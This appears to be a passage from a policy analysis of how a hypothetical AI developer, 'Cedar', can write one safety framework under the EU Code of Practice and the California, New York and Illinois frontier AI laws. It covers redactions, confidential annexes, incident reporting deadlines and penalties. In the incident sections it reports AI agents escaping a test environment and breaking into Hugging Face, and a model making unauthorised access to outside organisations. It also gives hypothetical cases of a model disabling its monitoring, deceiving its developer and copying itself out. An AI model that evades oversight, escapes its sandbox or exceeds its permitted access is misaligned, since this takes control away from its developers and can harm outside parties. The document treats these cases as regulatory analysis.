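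When a developer uses a single document, recommendations and promises appear side by side, and readers can confuse them. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends its fourth level of security for a model that can fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers at a comparable cost. It emphasises that the whole field must adopt this level, but elsewhere allows itself to proceed with a different level that it judges adequate. A quick reader might think Google DeepMind has promised fourth-level security for such a model, when it has promised only to judge which level is adequate.

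Cedar can avoid most of this confusion with a few plain sentences at the start of its compliance framework:

> This is our framework under the EU Code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It contains every procedure that those rules require us to describe. We mark commitments that apply in only one region. Our voluntary safety policy is a separate document, and nothing in it forms part of this framework.

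Cedar would then have to make those sentences true. It could not describe its release decisions only in the voluntary policy, as OpenAI partly does. It would also have to write "we will" for commitments and "we recommend" for advice to the industry. The voluntary policy would need its own notice explaining where its definitions differ.

For a company of Cedar's size, the best arrangement is therefore probably one compliance framework with regional labels and a separate, short voluntary policy. A company with no existing policy could reasonably start with only the compliance framework and add the voluntary policy when it wants to make promises it is not yet sure it can keep.

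## Public and confidential versions of the framework

A company with a single compliance framework may need two versions, one for the public and one for officials. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions. Under the EU Code, a developer gives the full text to the AI Office and publishes a summary only in some circumstances. Similar rules apply to other safety documents.

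| Document | What the public can read | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under the state laws | The framework, with permitted redactions | No separate copy at present |
| Framework under the EU Code | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The full text within five business days of approval |
| Transparency report under the state laws | The report, with permitted redactions, by the time of release | No separate copy |
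| Model report under the EU Code | A summary, on the same condition as for the framework | The full report by the time of release, with a possible short delay |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, under the state laws | Nothing | A summary, normally every three months |

### What a developer can cut in the states

The state laws require "clear and conspicuous" publication of the framework on the developer's website. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. New York and Illinois allow redactions on the same grounds.

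The list does not cover information that is merely embarrassing or commercially awkward. The trade secrets it refers to are the developer's own, so if an outside evaluator lets Cedar use a secret test method, Cedar may need another reason to withhold it, such as public safety. Foreign law is not on the list, so a European confidentiality rule would not by itself justify withholding information.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret. A black bar alone is not enough. Cedar might write:

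> Our filter blocks questions about [list removed]. The list names 40 pathogens and laboratory techniques. We removed it for public safety, because readers could use it to work out which questions the filter misses.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the statutes do not say when the five years start. If Cedar published a redacted framework in March 2027 and replaced it in September 2028, it would be safest to keep the unredacted version until at least September 2033.

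The redaction rules apply only to text that a developer has written and then cut, so a developer can avoid them by writing less. If Cedar's framework says only that the company "filters dangerous requests", and the list of pathogens is in an internal manual, Cedar has no redactions to explain. California's law gives developers plenty of freedom to do this, while New York's "in detail" requirement gives them less. The framework OpenAI published in May has no marked redactions, although parts of it are very general.

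State officials do not routinely see what a developer has redacted. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires developers to keep the unredacted information but does not require them to show it to anyone.

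In Illinois, the independent auditor will have access to the unredacted versions from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text allows the developer to require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and to restrict note-taking.

### What the AI Office receives

A company must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it. In Zacherl's copy of the Code, a framework is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals the company's own governance rules require. The deadline therefore depends on an internal decision, such as a committee vote, and not on publication.

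A company also has to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. If Cedar sent that notice on 4 January 2027, it would have to confirm the framework by 1 February and give the AI Office access by 8 February at the latest. These deadlines would apply even if Cedar did not plan to release the model until the autumn.

The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it does not explain when a summary is necessary. One is likely to be necessary when a safeguard depends on other companies. For example, if Cedar's model is safe only when the businesses that build on it check their customers' identities, those businesses need to know that. A developer does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are at least as safe as models whose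 risks it has already shown to be acceptable.

The company can leave details out of the summary if publishing them would weaken safeguards, and it can also leave out "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is probably broader than "trade secrets", and the Code does not require the company to mark or explain what it leaves out.

The condition matters most for developers that the states do not require to publish a framework. Alder's model is below the American compute threshold, and Birch's revenue is too low. Both could sign the EU Code, give their frameworks to the AI Office and publish nothing if they concluded that a summary was unnecessary. Cedar has to publish a framework in California anyway.

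Officials who receive these documents must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions, but under a 2001 regulation the institutions must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The Code also states that information companies submit about future developments may change, which should reassure a company that has to forecast when it will reach a higher risk tier.

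The European retention period is longer than the American one. A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Old versions of the framework are not on that list, but a company could keep them for the same period.

### Two kinds of report on each model

When Cedar releases a model, it needs a public transparency report for the states and a model report for the AI Office. In the transparency report, a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

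The European report is much more detailed. It includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

Some of this does not belong on a website. If a test asks the model to help make a nerve agent, a random sample might contain a useful answer. The state laws do not require samples, so Cedar can omit them from its transparency report without redacting anything.

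A company may redact the model report it gives the AI Office only where national security laws require it. The Code has no such exception for the framework, so an American company should keep classified material out of its framework.

The deadlines differ too. METR's guide says that a signatory must submit its model report before placing the model on the market, but the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

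If Cedar released a model on Monday 7 June 2027, its full report could reach the AI Office as late as 28 June. The state laws allow no delay, so the public could read a summary of the test results three weeks before the AI Office received them in full.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The summaries of risk from internal use that the states require have no public version. In California, developers can submit them through a confidential channel described on the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request.

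An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more of this information public. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access, and the legislature found that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

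Even the state receives only a summary. Suppose Cedar tests an unreleased model that writes much of the company's code, and the model switches off a monitoring tool in 3 of 2,000 trials. Cedar might write an 80-page assessment with transcripts, but send the state only two pages reporting that the model occasionally avoided monitoring and that Cedar has restricted the model's permissions.

The public might learn of the problem if Cedar later released the model. The transparency report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that Cedar carried out under its framework, which covers internal use. Cedar could reply that the late amendments show the legislature wanted to keep such findings confidential. Both readings are plausible.

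New York and Illinois also keep the summaries confidential, but some details differ:

- **Sharing with other agencies.** New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention these summaries.
- **Public reporting.** The yearly public reports in New York and Illinois can include anything the agencies consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, which might include lessons from the summaries. California's yearly reports on incidents and employees' disclosures have no such provision.
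- **Public records.** New York's exemption from its public-records law seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the law also requires a confidential channel for them.

New York's exemption does not mention frameworks. If the state office used its rulemaking power to collect unredacted frameworks, developers would have to rely on the general exceptions in the public-records law, such as the one for trade secrets.

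### Writing one text for both systems

Anyone in the world can read what Cedar publishes for California, including its competitors and the AI Office. Cedar therefore gains nothing by marking a passage confidential in Europe if it has to publish the same passage in America. Apart from permitted redactions, it can keep confidential only what the state laws do not require. That remainder is fairly small:

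- the forecast of when Cedar will reach a higher risk tier;
- the trigger points for quick tests between full assessments, and the reasons for them;
- the tiers for harmful manipulation;
- the argument that its tiers and safety margins keep the risks acceptable.

Cedar has to separate this material carefully. If it uses the full European text as its framework everywhere and blacks out the forecast on its website, it has arguably made a redaction under state law, which it must justify on one of the permitted grounds. If it puts the forecast in a separate European annex, the forecast is not part of its California framework, so Cedar does not have to justify withholding it.

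The introduction should mention the annex, because a reader might otherwise assume that the public text is complete:

> This is our framework under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the public part of our framework under the EU Code. A confidential annex for the AI Office contains our forecasts, test schedule, manipulation tiers and reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The annex adds to this text but does not change it.

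The last sentence prevents Cedar from quietly setting a looser threshold in the annex.

### What outsiders cannot check at OpenAI

OpenAI's public document only summarizes the framework the company keeps for the EU. Comparing this summary with the EU Code suggests what the unpublished version should add.

The public document has no forecast of when OpenAI will reach a higher tier. OpenAI writes that it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model, but does not justify its choice of trigger points. The document also has no manipulation tiers and leaves out the preset test scores that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model may have reached a new tier.

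The full version may contain all of this, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping a missing detail confidential or has never written it down. They also cannot check whether the summary is accurate, or whether OpenAI has changed the full version since publishing the summary. OpenAI's promise to publish material updates does not cover changes that affect only the European text.

The AI Office can compare the two versions, since it has access to one and can read the other online. Only OpenAI has all the documents, because California's Attorney General does not automatically receive the European version and the AI Office does not automatically receive California's internal-use summaries.

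### The argument over secrecy

Some details would help an attacker. Cedar's clause on model weights, for example, says that its systems check every stored copy once a day. An employee who wanted to alter a copy and then restore it would know roughly how much time they had. Cedar could reasonably redact how often it checks.

Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy. The model report can include new training techniques and evidence about which methods improve a model most, and competitors would find both valuable. If companies had to publish this information, they would probably write as little as possible, and the AI Office would learn less.

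However, these arguments apply to only a small part of most frameworks. A thief gains little from knowing which committee approves a release, and a competitor gains little from knowing the level at which a company considers a model dangerous.

Publishing frameworks also lets people outside government find weaknesses in them. Researchers could score twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, for example, because the companies had published them. A confidential framework gets a similar review only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the Office's staff but warned that they were too few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The experts recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

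In SB 53, California's legislature found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that the public would benefit from knowing more about companies' internal research. But the same law makes the internal-use summaries confidential.

Another objection is that two versions can become inconsistent by accident. Suppose Cedar keeps a full European framework and a separately written public one. In March, it raises a cyberattack threshold in the European text, but nobody updates the public text until June. For three months, Cedar's website would describe a rule the company no longer followed. Cedar could face claims in California that it had broken its published framework and misled the public. An annex reduces this risk because each shared rule appears only once, in the public text.

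Outside testing can partly make up for secrecy. The EU Code normally requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore show that a safeguard fails without reading the company's rules for it, but they cannot tell whether the company followed those rules.

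### Finding and reading the public version

A public framework can still be hard to use. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework through an online portal in December 2025. About two and a half weeks later, a reader complained on a forum that the document was hard to download or copy text from, and that the portal seemed to display the pages as images. The reader eventually obtained a PDF with help from Claude, Anthropic's model.

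Researchers need to search frameworks, quote them and compare versions, so the format matters. The state laws do not define clear and conspicuous publication or require a particular file format for the framework. Illinois's rule on machine-readable summaries covers only transparency reports.

The state laws also do not explicitly require companies to keep old versions online, but a reader may need the old text to check a company's reasons for a change. Cedar could avoid these problems by posting its framework as an ordinary web page and a searchable PDF, with dated copies of every earlier version.

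## Reporting one incident to several authorities

A framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The same laws also require the company to report certain incidents to officials, but the states and the EU differ sharply on when. A theft of model weights can require a report to the EU's AI Office within five days but no report in California. If a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring but harms nobody, the company might have to report it in California but not to the AI Office.

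### What counts as an incident

The three state laws use the term "critical safety incident". The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's text match. Each covers four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
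- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception category can apply when there is no harm. Unlike a catastrophic risk, weight theft and loss of control do not require the injury to be serious, so a broken finger could be enough.

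The category for catastrophic risks is hard to apply while the harm is still growing. Suppose a group uses a model to make a pathogen, and 12 people are in hospital so far. It would be safer to report at once, because the definition refers to harm resulting from a catastrophic risk and sets no separate minimum for that harm. A developer might still argue that the risk has not materialised until the casualties pass 50.

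The EU's term is "serious incident". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the AI Act's definition covers four kinds of outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. None of these has a threshold like the states' 50 people or $1 billion.

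The EU Code's reporting rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the copying of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. However, under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any other interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. This argument looks weak, since the Code names weight theft and the loss might count as serious harm to property. A company that has not signed the Code could make the argument more convincingly, because only the Act binds that company.

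### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
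| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
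| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report |

Section 15(c) of the Illinois text sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Crowell & Moring's account of the signed Act and METR's guide give the same figure. Some summaries instead give 15 days, which is California's deadline.

New York's two starting points can produce two deadlines, because a company often has enough evidence for a reasonable belief a day or more before it formally determines that an incident has occurred. The statute joins the two starting points with "or" and does not say which takes priority, so a developer should use the earlier one. California's law does not define "discovering", so it is also unclear whether strong suspicion is enough to start the deadline there.

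The EU Code's deadlines for the initial report are:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights duties.

These deadlines also apply when the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The Code allows departures from them in exceptional circumstances. Article 55 sets no number of days and requires a report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A non-signatory therefore has more flexibility but less certainty about when it must report.

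A state report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

The initial European report has seven parts: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. Later reports add any related patterns the company has found, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis that includes the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where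 possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

### A theft with a later injury

Suppose someone steals the weights of Cedar's frontier model on Monday 3 May 2027, when all the reporting duties are in force. Cedar has signed the EU Code. Nobody is hurt until six days later, when criminals use the stolen model to attack a factory in Ohio and a machine starts unexpectedly, breaking a worker's arm.

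| Time | What happens | Clock that starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 May, 09:00 | An alert shows that someone has moved a copy of the weights | Probably none, unless the alert alone makes a breach reasonably likely | None |
| Monday 3 May, 15:00 | Cedar confirms that an outsider has copied the weights | EU, cybersecurity breach: five days | Saturday 8 May |
| Friday 7 May, 12:00 | Cedar sends its initial report to the AI Office | EU, update: four weeks | Friday 4 June |
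| Sunday 9 May, 10:00 | The attack injures the worker, but Cedar does not know | None | None |
| Monday 10 May, 08:00 | Investigators tell Cedar about the injury and send strong evidence that the criminals used its model | New York and Illinois: 72 hours. California: 15 days, if this counts as discovery. EU, serious harm to health: 15 days, if the injury is serious enough | New York and Illinois: Thursday 13 May, 08:00. California and EU: Tuesday 25 May |
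| Monday 10 May, 20:00 | Investigators find that the criminals can still control dangerous machinery at two other factories | The three states' rule on imminent danger: 24 hours | Tuesday 11 May, 20:00 |
| Tuesday 11 May, 14:00 | Cedar's own analysis confirms that the criminals used its model | New York, determination: 72 hours. California, on a later reading of discovery: 15 days | New York: Friday 14 May, 14:00, but the earlier deadline is safer. California: Wednesday 26 May |

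The Code refers to "days" here and to "business days" elsewhere, so Cedar should not assume that a Saturday deadline moves to Monday. It should file by Friday, even though it does not yet know who took the weights or why. Under "harm and victims", it can write that it knows of no injuries.

For the first week, none of the three states requires a report. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in an injury. Cedar might argue that the criminals' attack, not the unauthorised copying, caused the injury. The statutes do not define "results in", but staying silent on that basis would be risky, because harm from a stolen model will nearly always involve a later decision by whoever has it.

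The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If Cedar had learned on Thursday that the thieves planned to attack the factory, the theft would not yet have been a critical safety incident, so the rule would not have required a warning. Cedar should call the police anyway. The rule does apply on Monday evening. A call to the FBI may then satisfy it, but Cedar should still file the ordinary state reports.

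It is unclear whether the worker's injury counts as a separate serious incident in the EU. A broken arm may not be "serious harm", and the Code does not specify whether the injury must occur in Europe. The simplest solution is to send the AI Office an updated report by 25 May, well before the four-week update is due.

Small changes to the facts change which authorities receive a report:

- **No injury.** Only the EU Code requires a report. The state laws never do, however valuable or dangerous the stolen model is.
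- **The model copies itself out.** If it deceived Cedar's monitoring to do so, the state clocks might start on the first day, provided that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- **The weights belong to Alder.** Alder's model is below the American compute threshold, so the states would not require a report even if the attack killed someone. Alder would have to report to the AI Office.
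- **The weights belong to Birch.** Birch's low revenue does not exempt it, because the state reporting duty applies to every frontier developer.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable theft more broadly. A theft of weights was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cedar would probably have had to report before the injury under that version. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

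### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules were not yet in effect, but they use the same definition as California's, so the same analysis would apply to a similar incident in 2027.

The break-in does not fit most of that definition. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but the known harm was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

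The deception category is the closest match. It can apply even though the agents were being evaluated, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and a test of hacking skills would probably not qualify. But escaping a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. OpenAI would have to report only if the agents had used deceptive techniques against the company itself in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

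Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

The break-in fits the European rules better, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. For example, if engineers stopped an escape before the agents reached another company's systems, the incident might cause none of the harms the Act lists.

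It is less certain that the Act applies at all, because it excludes research models that are not yet on the market. A company testing an unreleased model can argue that the reporting duty has not started, even if the model has affected people outside the company. This argument would make the duty weakest for some of the most capable models.

#### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, though it may not have been required to (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The timing suggests that the report was about Hugging Face. OpenAI did not file one for a separate incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the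 Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the Office found the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. They cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

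There is no public record of OpenAI reporting the break-in to California's Office of Emergency Services. A report could exist without a public record, because incident reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

### One procedure inside the company

Cedar could train its staff to recognise each legal definition, but an engineer who finds a problem at 3 a.m. should not have to decide whether it is a "critical safety incident". It is easier to use one broad internal definition and leave the legal questions to a smaller team. Cedar's might read:

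> An incident is any event in which one of our models, or someone with unauthorised access to it, causes harm, gets around our controls or deceives us. Suspected incidents and near misses count.

The definition covers all of Cedar's models, including those below the legal thresholds, and staff log everything that meets it. Cedar also needs outside information, because it may not be the first to learn of an injury. The EU Code requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and businesses that build on the model to report problems.

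A duty officer then works through a short list of questions:

1. Is anyone in imminent danger? If so, call the appropriate authority immediately and sort out the legal basis later.
2. Which laws cover this model and this company?
3. Has anyone died or suffered an injury, however minor?
4. Did the model deceive Cedar, and does this show a higher catastrophic risk?
5. Did the event involve stolen weights, a cyberattack, critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights?

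Questions 3 and 4 identify most of the events the states cover, and question 5 identifies most of those the EU covers. The officer repeats the questions whenever new facts emerge, since an injury on day six can turn an event the states don't cover into one with a 72-hour deadline.

The officer also has to record when the first alert arrived, when Cedar had enough evidence for a reasonable belief, when it confirmed the facts, and when it learned that its model was involved. Without these records, Cedar would struggle to show that it met New York's deadline, or to explain why it reported to California on a different day.

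Crowell & Moring advises companies to plan their response around the strictest deadline, which it identifies as Illinois's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. California and New York have the same rule. When nobody is in imminent danger, the shortest deadline is the EU's two days for critical infrastructure, so 48 hours is a better default than 72. Cedar could aim to finish its legal assessment within 24 hours and have a draft report ready within 48, though it would not have to send that draft to every authority.

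Cedar can base all its reports on one dated account of what happened, which model was involved, who was harmed and what the company has done. It sends each state a short statement drawn from that account, with the reasons the event qualifies, and sends the AI Office the longer version. If Cedar later corrects a fact, it should correct it in every report, because officials might see a discrepancy as an attempt to mislead them.

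The framework only needs to describe this procedure, although New York requires the description to be detailed. Cedar could name the duty officer's role, describe the questions and promise to meet each law's deadline. It should publish the 48-hour target only if it is confident of meeting it, as with the 24-hour limit in its clause on model weights.

### The cost of reporting early and often

Early reports contain little evidence, which is their most obvious drawback. Three days after an attack, Cedar may know that the criminals used a model similar to its own without being sure it was the stolen copy. The people who could find out are also trying to stop the attack, and every hour they spend on a report delays that work.

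The laws reduce this problem in different ways. The states allow amended reports. The EU Code lets a company file an incomplete report if the company records what is missing. The Code also recognises that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. New York's law has no matching statement, though it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

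A broad internal definition also encourages over-reporting. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If Cedar had 80 such events in a year and sent each one to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, it would write 320 initial reports. No law would require most of them, and officials could easily miss the few important ones.

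Reporting too little also has drawbacks. In the factory example, the AI Office learns of the theft two days before the attack, while the American agencies that might help prevent it have no right to a report. A voluntary warning on the first day could have given the police almost a week to look for the thieves. It is therefore probably best to log events broadly, report to each authority when an event meets that authority's definition or it is unclear whether it does, and add voluntary reports when officials could use the information to prevent harm.

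### Common forms and shared intake

Each authority currently has its own reporting channel. The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the list of information in the EU Code. One criticism, from act legal, is that it has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This matters because one incident can produce several reports over many months.

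In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents through the confidential portal that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also uses for internal-use summaries. Cal OES's page introducing the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the statute but does not give examples of reportable incidents or explain when a developer has "discovered" one.

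Cal OES has not yet published anything about the incidents it has reviewed. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no reports as filed. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, which will be difficult with so few frontier developers. If it described a single incident in any detail, readers could probably guess the company.

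A common form for the three states would be easy to design, because their laws require almost the same information. It could also work for the EU if it included the seven parts of the initial European report, the reasons the event qualifies under each law, and a box for internal use. The main obstacle is that the laws' definitions differ. A shared form would save Cedar some typing, but Cedar would still have to decide which authorities should receive it and when.

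The main international effort is the Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents, developed by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission said it seeks alignment with this framework when it issued draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical or hiring tools. If a hospital tool built on Cedar's model seriously harmed a patient, the tool's provider might have to report under Article 73 and Cedar under Article 55. Latham & Watkins describe the Article 55 duty as similar but separate, so a common form for Article 73 would not automatically cover Cedar's report.

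With shared intake, a developer would file once and officials would pass the report to the other authorities. The state laws already allow some sharing. New York's office can send incident reports to other governmental entities, a phrase broad enough to include agencies in other states. California and Illinois allow reports to be shared with their own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, which may not include agencies in other states. The developer must still file with each authority, even if officials share its reports. The state laws do allow designated federal reporting rules to replace their own, but New York would still require a copy of each federal report.

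## Audits and penalties when one document answers to several enforcers

If a developer breaks a promise in a shared framework, up to four enforcers can act on the same failure. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can each seek to fine the developer for not following its framework. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act rather than the framework, which it treats as evidence of whether the developer complied.

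### Who can impose a fine

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, which illustrates the approach of the state laws, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The Attorney General does not have to show that the failure hurt anyone or that the law required the developer to make the commitment it broke. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the fines in the three states, and Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European fines.

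| | What the enforcer can penalise | Who brings the case | Maximum fine | Since or from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Breaking the framework, missing or deficient documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | The same | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
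| Illinois | The same, and failing to have an audit | Attorney General | As in New York | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU | Breaking the AI Act, or failing to comply with the Commission's requests and orders | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Cedar has $5 billion in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be 0.02% of that, while the European maximum would be $150 million. But the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It must also consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the fine, which should help a signatory that mostly kept them.

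### One missed evaluation, four authorities

Suppose Cedar combines the EU Code's duties on outside evaluators and six-monthly reassessments in one sentence:

> An independent external evaluator will test each of our most capable models at least every six months.

This sentence is stricter than the Code because it leaves out the exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Cedar publishes it in the framework it uses everywhere. An evaluator finishes one round of tests on 14 January 2028, so the next is due by 14 July. In June the evaluator withdraws, and its replacement does not finish until 1 September, seven weeks late. Cedar's own staff complete the July reassessment on time and find no new danger.

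Cedar promised an external evaluation, which California's SB 53 does not require, and missed its deadline. The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, and Cedar's own tests would count in its favour. If Cedar wrote in August that it had fully followed its framework, that statement might be a further violation unless Cedar made it reasonably and in good faith.

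New York's Attorney General could bring the same case. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if Cedar had already broken the New York law, for example by missing an incident-reporting deadline in 2027.

Illinois has the same fines, but Cedar's auditor would also have to consider the delay. If the auditor judged it a material deviation, the published audit report would describe it and explain why it happened. Officials in California, New York and the EU could read that report.

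The AI Office in Brussels would ask whether Cedar had assessed and mitigated its risks as Article 55 requires. Cedar could show that it had reassessed the model on time and looked for another evaluator. But it committed to following its framework when it signed the EU Code, and it must record the lapse in its next yearly review. The AI Office would probably request an explanation before it considered a fine. Its case would be much stronger if Cedar had skipped the reassessment.

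Cedar wrote the promise for Brussels, but the American states could probably enforce it most easily, because they only need to show that the test was late. The maximum fines for a first violation in each state would total $3 million.

### How limiting words change the result

Beginning the sentence with "For models subject to the AI Act" would not have helped Cedar. Cedar sells the model in Europe, so the model is subject to the AI Act, and it is also a frontier model in all three states. The added words limit which models the promise covers, but not who can enforce it. They would protect Cedar only if the late test concerned a model that it kept off the European market.

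Cedar could limit the promise by law instead:

> Under the EU Code, we will have an independent external evaluator test each of our most capable models at least every six months. This commitment is not part of our framework under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

This is stronger, but no court has tested it. The state laws define a framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An Attorney General could argue that outside tests for biological weapons risk fit this definition whatever Cedar calls them. Cedar could reply that the states did not require the promise, and that it told readers plainly which promises it was making to whom. Moving the sentence to the confidential European annex would strengthen Cedar's position but hide the promise from the public.

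It is probably better to write the exception into the promise:

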